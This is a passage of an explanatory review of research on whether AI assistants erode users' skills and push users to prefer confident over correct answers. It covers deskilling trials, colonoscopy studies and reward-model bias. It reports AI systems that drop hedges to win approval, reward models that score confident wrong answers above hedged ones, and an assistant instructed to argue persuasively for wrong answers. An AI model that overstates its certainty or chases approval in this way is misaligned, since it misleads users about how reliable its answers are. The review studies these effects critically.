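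Better assistants make the low-skill outcome more likely. If the assistant's skill is 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and delegation of one ninth. Huang and Vishnoi prove that improving the assistant never increases the share that a learner with a given skill can safely delegate. A better assistant can also seem to help for much longer, since an unaided learner takes longer to catch up with it.

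### A loss from which nobody profits

No one in this model gains from the learner's decline, and Huang and Vishnoi stress that misaligned incentives do not cause it. A loss of skill among an assistant's users would therefore not be evidence of steering.

The decline can also be hard to notice. In the low-skill outcome, her long-run loss per task is 0.25, lower than the 0.33 she started with, so a manager who compared only her finished work at the beginning and end would see an improvement.

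A provider could still exploit the result. Once her skill has fallen to 0.1, the provider could cut the assistant's skill from 0.5 to 0.2 and she would keep delegating more. If her skill were still at its original 0.4, the same cut would lead her to start taking work back.

Huang and Vishnoi present their model as a description of possible patterns and have not calibrated it to people, so its unit of time could be a week or a decade. Its extreme outcomes also follow from the strong assumptions that practice eventually makes everyone perfect and that a person who delegates everything eventually loses all she gained from practice. In reality, a mediocre chess player can practise for forty years and remain mediocre, so she would lose less by delegating some of her practice than the model implies.

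They tried several variations, mostly through simulations, and kept finding the same two outcomes. If the learner studies the assistant's answers, for example, she keeps some skill even in the low-skill outcome. When she learns from the answers at half the strength of decay, her long-run skill there is 0.17 instead of 0. If she overestimates the assistant, more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome.

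The model makes the testable prediction that learners who start on opposite sides of the dividing curve will move apart in skill and in how much they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate the curve from records of delegated tasks and occasional unaided tests, but they illustrate the method only with synthetic data.

Their learner reacts to recent results and does not plan, but planning ahead may not protect her from losing skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes a model by Caosun and Aral in which someone who looks ahead can rationally accept a long-run loss of skill. That can be reasonable, much as a person may choose to forget long division.

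In Singh and colleagues' model, an employer decides how much work goes through its staff. It has a reason to keep them in practice, because someone has to do the job when the AI fails. It will invest most in its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn, unless workers can easily move to jobs that teach them more. In that case it may invest most in the highly skilled workers it wants to attract. An individual subscriber has no employer to keep her in practice, so she is probably more exposed to the feedback that Huang and Vishnoi describe.

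### Skills that people did not acquire

The experiments on programmers and pupils mostly show that people learned less with AI than they would have without it. This is different from losing knowledge they already had, though both count as deskilling.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at Anthropic, ran a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. Singh and colleagues add that the task involved a programming library new to the participants, and that AI saved them little time on average.

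The engineers with AI did particularly badly on questions that asked them to diagnose errors in the code. Reviewing an assistant's code takes the same skill, so the result supports the idea that people who learn with AI may miss more of its mistakes. It doesn't show a loss of skill, because the engineers didn't know the library beforehand. And a quiz after one short task can't show whether the engineers with AI would catch up after a few weeks of using the library.

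Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe a much larger trial in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In the autumn of 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group used only textbooks and notes. The pupils then took a test without help.

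| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with control | Test score, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

These are relative differences, so a pupil who would have scored 60 on the test would score about 50 after practising with GPT Base. Bastani and colleagues think the pupils who practised with GPT Base used it as a crutch. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT Base had been instructed to act as a mathematics tutor, so a simple instruction was evidently not enough to protect learning.

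GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, which is good evidence that the way an assistant helps makes a difference. But it combined hints with teachers' input, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Its pupils also learned no more than the control group, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. A school that judged the software by practice results would have thought both versions were very successful.

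The amount of help people request may also matter. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. During the middle part of the experiment, some could accept a small penalty to have an always accurate simulated AI reveal the position of one object, while others could have it reveal three. A control group got no help.

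Most people improved over the hour. But those who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly on average, compared with 4.99 for people of similar initial ability who had never asked. These heavy users also took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. Light users did about as well as similar people who had not used AI.

People chose how often to ask, so this comparison doesn't show that heavy use caused the difference. Those who found the puzzles confusing may have asked more and learned less. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable and gives much weaker evidence of harm. People offered three positions did about as well afterwards as the control group. People offered only one did somewhat worse, but the difference could fairly easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

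Telling people about the harm may not be enough to change how they use AI. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Poulidis and others in which learners asked for too much help even though they understood that it would harm them later.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. They tested whether people give up more easily and perform worse after using AI.

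In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems that became gradually harder. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

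| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group, control | Skipped: AI group, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57%, 73% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw. The analysis left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. A person who was bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI, but a similar person in the control group would probably fail. This rule and an attention check excluded 25% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI group.

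Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second, larger experiment. This time everyone first attempted three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those results to exclude about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions to the easy problems and removed it before the test, so that the page changed for both groups.

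The AI group still solved fewer problems, but the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The evidence for the paper's broad claim that AI makes people more likely to give up is therefore weaker than its summary suggests, since the largest experiment did not clearly find this effect overall.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants answered five questions with or without AI and then three more alone. The two groups differed significantly in both solving and skipping, which makes it less likely that the effect is limited to arithmetic. In this experiment, however, the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time. The skipping result therefore includes people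 who guessed as well as people who openly gave up.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability. This is doubtful, since people who have had less practice will find a problem harder and may skip it for that reason. But the AI group did not do worse only because it skipped more. In the first experiment, it solved about 71% of the problems it attempted, while the control group solved about 82%.

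Most of the difference in performance probably comes from missed practice and reduced effort, since people are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in ten minutes. The control group had just solved a series of problems and seen the correct answer after each mistake, whereas many people in the AI group had copied answers. Some participants may also have been annoyed, because the final problems came right after they lost access to the AI, and nobody tested them again the next day.

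### People who wanted answers and people who wanted hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it.

| Reported use | Share of the AI group | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

The control group solved 77% of the problems. People who asked for answers skipped 13% of the problems, while those who asked for hints skipped 5%. These results don't necessarily show that asking for answers causes the harm or that asking for hints is harmless.

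The results for people who did not use the AI cast doubt on this conclusion. They solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than the control group, though neither group had any help. Ignoring an AI in the sidebar is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The same kind of difference could explain some of the gap between people who wanted answers and those who wanted hints. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but three easy problems are a poor guide to how people will handle harder ones.

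Bastani and colleagues provide better evidence for hints because they chose which pupils received them. The two studies broadly agree, so an assistant that gives hints probably harms learning less than one that gives answers. But users may not choose an assistant that gives hints. Most of Liu and colleagues' participants wanted answers, though they had little reason to care about learning fractions.

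Liu and colleagues suggest that AI may change how long people think a task should take. After an assistant has solved several problems in seconds, five minutes of unaided work feels slow. This resembles the changing reference point in Helson's theory, applied to effort. Each use of the assistant would then make the next use more attractive. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments measured neither process. If the first explanation is right, users could even become harder to please in one respect, because they would lose patience with slow assistants too.

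### Skills that experienced doctors may have lost

A study can show that people have lost a skill only if they had it to begin with. The best-known example concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Some clinics now use software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. This software doesn't converse with doctors, so its effects are only a rough guide to those that language-model assistants might have.

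Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software, before and after it arrived. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

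The centres belonged to a trial network, but the study was observational, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software. The patients or the season could have differed between the two periods. If doctors tended to use the software on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, for example, the examinations without it would have found fewer even with no loss of skill. Adjusting for other recorded factors did not remove the association, but it can't rule out every such difference.

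A study in Norway found no comparable loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used detection software. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

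| Doctors | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before they started using it. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better, which is roughly what chance would produce.

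The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they performed the unaided examinations, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after people stop using AI. If so, it may be a loss of attention more than of skill. They cite an experiment by Troya and others in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had detection software. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark a growth might look less carefully when it is switched off.

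The Norwegian result also has a simpler explanation. The software made no detectable difference to the experienced doctors even while it was running, so they may never have relied on it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill by having a tool they don't rely on. The study could also have missed a moderate loss, because it included only 13 doctors and some of the less experienced ones performed few examinations at the end.

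The results don't fit neatly with Huang and Vishnoi's prediction that beginners are the most vulnerable. The apparent loss occurred among experienced Polish doctors, while the less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no sign of one. But the Norwegian doctors used the software during one fixed phase and could not keep increasing their reliance on it, so the Norwegian study did not test the feedback in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

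The clearest example of people forgetting skills they had used at work predates language-model assistants. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, told Scientific American about accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When their employer removed it, they could no longer do several routine tasks. Deskilling may therefore take years to appear, in which case most experiments on assistants so far would have been too short to detect it.

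### Judging the news after a month with AI

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied a skill closer to checking an assistant's answers. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they asked people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. The final analysis covered 67 people who completed three sessions over four weeks.

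In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The chatbot could search the web, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade people of the correct answer. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

Accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline came from participants mistaking fake items for real ones. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed.

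There are good reasons to be cautious about reading this decline as a loss of skill. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the decline as relative to performance before the study started, but the comparison uses judgments that participants made in week 0 after talking to the chatbot. A better measure of lasting change is their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot. That accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, a change that was not statistically significant.

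The study also had no group that judged news without AI. By the third session, people may have been tired or bored, and they might have become careless even without AI. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may explain part of the decline. The results are fairly good evidence that the conversations did not teach people to spot fake news, but much weaker evidence that people lost an ability they already had.

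MIT News reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes even as their performance declined. People who wrongly believe their skill is intact have little reason to ask someone else to check an answer. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people who were confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically about AI's work, but critical thinking doesn't much help someone who no longer knows what to look for.

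Rani and colleagues also compared 21 conversational strategies. Before using the chatbot in each session, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes, while people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. These are correlations, and with 21 strategies compared, a few might be due to chance, but they are consistent with the GPT Tutor results.

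### Whether people then accept worse answers

None of these studies measured whether people later accepted worse answers from an assistant. The engineers' quiz tested whether they could find errors in code, but nobody offered them faulty code from an assistant to accept or reject. Participants in the news study accepted more fake news items by the end, but those items were not answers from the chatbot.

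Participants in the news study also had almost no chance to show whether they would catch the chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. Participants who had been wrong at first changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and those who had been right almost always kept their answer. Following the chatbot was sensible under these conditions. Seeing what participants did when the chatbot was confidently wrong would have been more informative.

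Measures of skill alone can't show whether AI assistants make users easier to satisfy. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people regularly with AI switched off and calculating how fast their unaided performance changes. They have tried the measure only in simulations. It would pick up a fall in a doctor's unaided detection rate. But it would miss the loss to a pupil whose unaided score rose from 40 to 50 while using AI when it would have risen to 60 without it, because any rise counts as acceptable. It also doesn't measure how pupils judge the assistant after their skill has changed.

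A direct experiment would randomly assign people to learn a task with or without an assistant for a month, then give everyone the same flawed answers. Participants would mark any errors they noticed before deciding whether to accept the answer, correct it or do the task themselves. If those who learned with AI noticed as many errors as the others but accepted more of the answers, they would have either come to tolerate the errors or lost the ability to do better alone. Repeating the test a few weeks later would separate lasting changes from tiredness and annoyance.

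Such an experiment could also include an assistant that gives hints, as Bastani and colleagues' trial did. Their two chatbots had very different effects on learning, but the researchers had designed those differences. To find out whether developers' rewards favour deskilling, researchers would have to compare assistants trained for different goals, such as immediate approval and how well users later perform without help. In the Turkish school, a reward based on practice results would have favoured the chatbot that did less harm, but one based on pupils' ratings might have favoured the other, if pupils liked getting answers as much as Liu and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

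## Preference for confident over correct answers

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant whether she needs a visa. It could reply "You don't need a visa" or "I think you don't need a visa, but check with the embassy". Both replies make the same guess, so they are equally likely to be correct. They differ only in expressed confidence, which is how certain an answer sounds. If she prefers the first reply, an assistant can please her just by leaving out its doubts.

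People may already favour answers that sound certain. It would be preference drift only if using assistants made them favour such answers more.

### Why confidence is cheap to supply

Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive. Suppose the traveller scores a hedged answer 0 and a confident one 0.2, because the confident answer saves her a search. Confident answers are wrong 40% of the time, and she takes off 1 whenever she notices an error. If she notices a share *d* of the errors, a confident answer scores 0.2 − 0.4*d* on average.

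| Share of errors she notices | Confident answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.08 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | +0.08 | 0 |

The user chooses the confident answer over the hedged one whenever she notices fewer than half of the errors. If she gets worse at spotting errors, or checks less closely, the share she notices may fall from 70% to 30%, and she will switch to the confident answer. She would still like certainty and mind wrong answers exactly as much as before, though someone watching her choices would think her taste had changed.

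A developer could get the same increase in approval by improving the answers, but that would be harder than deleting "I think". If the user still noticed 70% of errors, the share of wrong answers would have to fall from 40% to about 17%, which could take a better model or a lot of extra computation.

Her approval doesn't reflect the errors she misses. If a wrong answer about a visa counts as −1 for her whether she notices it in the conversation or at the airport, the confident answer is worth −0.2 to her in every row of the table.

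However, choosing confident answers more often can also be sensible. If the assistant improves until it is wrong only 10% of the time, the confident answer scores at least 0.1 even if the user notices every error. A study of drift would therefore have to hold the assistant's accuracy constant.

### Certain, plain and hedged wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people respond to wording alone. They showed 25 people questions about little-known capital cities and only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". Participants could either rely on the answer or say they would look it up later. Nearly 90% relied on the AI when it sounded certain, and about 90% chose to look up the answer when it hedged.

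Nearly 90% also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is". Doubt therefore seems to put people off more than certainty attracts them. An assistant can earn the bonus in the illustration just by not mentioning its doubts. When Zhou and colleagues gave exam questions to nine models from 2023 without asking how sure they were, only about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt.

These results concern reliance, which is different from liking. Participants couldn't see the answer and probably didn't know the capital, so they had only the wording to judge by. Following the wording was also reasonable, because when Zhou and colleagues prompted the models to express their certainty, 53% of the answers that sounded certain were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones.

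*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeated the test with bilingual speakers, 45 for each language paired with English. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording on exam questions. They multiplied this rate by the rate at which participants relied on strongly worded answers to estimate how often people would rely on one that was wrong.

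| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The estimate assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That holds for participants who saw only the first few words, but a real user would sometimes recognise a mistake.

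GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but this may not protect Japanese speakers, because the same participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues had expected that people might discount hedges in Japanese because they are common in ordinary Japanese. How people interpret an expression of doubt therefore seems to depend on what they are used to hearing. The study doesn't show that an assistant can change how people interpret doubt, because its participants had learned the conventions of each language from other people.

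Length can also make an answer more convincing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, and participants overestimated this accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

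### Raters and the models that imitate them

Developers often train assistants using a reward model, which predicts how human raters would judge an answer. Zhou and colleagues examined collections of these judgments and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. They identify training on human feedback as a major contributor to overconfident wording.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models directly. According to the paper, an unbiased reward model should score a confident correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Every model tested reversed the last two, scoring confident wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. Adding a hedge to the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. An assistant trained with such a reward model would get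 higher scores by dropping its hedges, especially when it is wrong.

The researchers then adjusted the reward models to respond less strongly to hedging. This significantly reduced the bias in every model, and how much the adjusted models valued hedges depended on how uncertain they actually were. Learning from human judgments therefore does not inevitably produce the bias.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, makes the more sweeping argument that training produces a system indifferent to truth, because raters reward helpful, fluent answers and penalise "I don't know". DeVilling compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The paper offers no new measurements, and it goes too far in treating truth as absent from the reward, since OpenAI, for example, also rewards correctness. But rewarding correctness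 may not change how confidently a model words its answers. In DeVilling's example, a model answers 50 questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right. Its internal confidence is perfectly accurate, but it can still state all 50 answers as facts.

Raters' choices may also be a poor guide to their lasting preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a tentative explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the rejected answer, which flatly stated that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. Wu didn't study confidence, so this case is only suggestive. But if people can sincerely defend either answer, a vote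 for the confident one may reflect the moment of choosing as much as a lasting preference.

### When hedging helps

Accurate hedges help people judge a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues wrote explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence and compared them with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. When the two matched, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

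*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a joint task. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns where the partner was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the correct turns fell from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant change. But no real assistant knows exactly when it is wrong. When the researchers used a less accurate rule for placing hedges, a hedge on a correct turn lowered people's rating of its correctness from about 82 to 59 out of 100.

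Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and others in which people trusted an AI more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. This doesn't fit a simple preference for certainty, although someone may trust an assistant for admitting doubt and still find the admission annoying when they need a quick answer.

The hedges that models produce unprompted are much less useful than the ones in these experiments. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. If a reader were given one right answer and one wrong one and judged only by the wording, they would identify the right one 56% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

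The models were especially bad at flagging guesses about what a question meant. When they answered questions that left out necessary information, only 5.7% of their answers first stated an assumption or pointed out the gap. A user who learned to ignore such an assistant's hedges would lose little information, but would also miss one of the few warnings it gave.

### Confident errors without any change in users

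Raters' dislike of doubt is only one possible cause of confident errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make up answers because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They compare a model to a student facing a hard exam question, who should always guess if a wrong answer loses no more marks than a blank.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) sets out the arithmetic of guessing on tests. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so it should guess. The same is true at any probability above zero. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, the expected score for guessing is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model should answer only when it is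 more than 50% sure.

This problem would exist even if every user valued doubt and caught every error. If Kalai and colleagues are right, a rise in confident errors could come from heavier training on such tests, and would not show that users had come to prefer confidence. But the argument explains guessing better than it explains tone. A test that marks only the final answer gives the same score to "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, but maybe Nouakchott". Explaining why an assistant leaves out "I'm not sure" probably still requires looking at what raters prefer.

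Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the leading tests are scored instead of adding separate tests for made-up answers. A developer trying to do well on twenty tests that reward guessing has little reason to care about one that penalises it.

Changing the rewards in training doesn't easily teach a model when to abstain. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right and wrong answers improved accuracy but stopped models from abstaining at all. When the researchers gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, models often refused every question. Early in training, a model gets most hard questions wrong, so refusing them scores better than answering. Once it refuses everything, it can't discover which questions it could answer.

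*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Developers can therefore reduce confident errors even if users don't yet value doubt, but they may hesitate if users rate the more cautious assistant lower.

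### Users who learn that a confident answer was wrong

When people find out which answers were wrong, they quickly become less willing to accept confident answers. This is the opposite of what we would expect over time if using assistants strengthened a preference for confidence.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had people play a betting game with a simulated AI. The AI answered 60 questions based on made-up premises, so nobody could know the answers, and gave its confidence in each answer as a percentage. Participants decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then saw the outcome. For most questions, the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, but after ten questions, some groups saw a run of wrong answers given with high confidence.

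| Confident errors | Average bet afterwards, up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct decisions afterwards, up to question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

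A single confident error had no statistically significant effect, but three were enough to lower bets. Five lowered them by about 1.4 cents, and further errors did not lower them any more. After a long run of errors, participants gradually got better again at judging when the AI was right, but their bets hardly recovered. In the first version of the experiment, those who had seen five confident errors later earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the group that saw none. By then the AI's confidence was a good guide again, so they were losing money by betting too cautiously.

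People who saw the AI express too little confidence in correct answers lost much less trust. Confident errors in one subject, such as mathematics, also lowered bets on others, such as trivia, though by less. Participants who saw no misleading confidence bet more as the game went on, so an AI that expressed doubt in the right places gained trust with use.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar lasting effect when the AI expressed its confidence in words instead of percentages. Their participants played 50 rounds and saw the result after each one. In one version, the AI sounded certain about five wrong answers among the first twenty. Participants scored lower in those rounds, and also in the later rounds, when answers that sounded certain were right again.

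Both experiments are evidence against users coming to prefer confident answers, but they made it unusually easy to learn which answers were wrong. Participants saw whether each answer was right within seconds, and had points or money at stake. The betting game took less than seven minutes on average, too short to show whether distrust would fade over a week. In ordinary use, people may learn of a mistake late, as when a traveller finds out at the airport that advice about a visa was wrong, or never, as can happen with advice about a quarrel with a sister.

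### Users who never find out

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who learned the right answers with people who did not. Participants first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

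The clearest results come from the third experiment, in which the researchers randomly chose which of the 420 participants would see the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which the participant had answered correctly and felt very sure about, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of participants in conversations who switched to the wrong answer.

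| Saw the correct answers? | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers became much more resistant to an assistant that had been wrong. Those who didn't see them gave up a correct answer about as readily whether the assistant had been right or wrong before, since the difference between 38% and 48% was not significant. Seeing the answers also had a drawback, because people who knew the assistant had been right four times were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong.

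People quickly came to distrust the assistant that was always wrong, but not completely. In the first experiment, where everyone saw the correct answers, its first conversation persuaded 56% of the people who disagreed with it, and its fourth persuaded 35%. But when it then argued about a question people had felt unsure about, it persuaded 61% of them.

People who never saw the correct answers did not generally become easier to persuade as they had more conversations. In the second experiment, which gave nobody the answers, the assistant's success did not change systematically over the first four conversations. One group in the third experiment did become easier to persuade, but its figure for the fourth conversation comes from only 18 people. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and falls when people see evidence of errors. If so, the main danger of not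 getting feedback is that people keep trusting the assistant as much as they did at the start.

These experiments varied how accurate the assistant was, while drift toward confidence would concern how certain it sounds. Certainty alone seems to have persuaded relatively few people. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message stating, without any hedging, which answer was correct. It changed the minds of 17% of people, compared with 42% for a conversation. Reasons, or something that looked like reasons, apparently mattered more, much as longer explanations did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

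What people already knew gave them some protection. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations, from all four experiments, in which the assistant's earlier record could not explain the result. When participants had been 90% sure of their own answer, an assistant arguing for the truth succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than one arguing for a falsehood, compared with about 1 point when they had been 50% sure. This fits the break-even illustration. A user who no longer knows a subject well could become easier to persuade with confident errors, even if her preference for confidence never grows. However, these results compare different questions and people, and nobody followed a person whose knowledge was fading.

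No study appears to have tracked people's preference for confident answers over months of using an assistant, so the second claim remains untested. There is also no strong reason to expect the preference to change in only one direction. If an assistant sounds equally sure of everything, users may eventually treat its certainty as a habit of speech, as Japanese speakers seem to do with hedges.

Researchers could test whether assistants make people prefer confident answers by randomly assigning participants to assistants that give the same answers but express different degrees of doubt. They would later tell only some participants which answers were wrong. At the start and again after several months, all participants would choose between confident and hedged versions of the same saved answers, first without help and then with every error marked. If they chose confident versions more often than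 before only when errors were unmarked, they had probably become worse at noticing mistakes. If they also did so when errors were marked, they would have come to value confidence more or to mind being wrong less.
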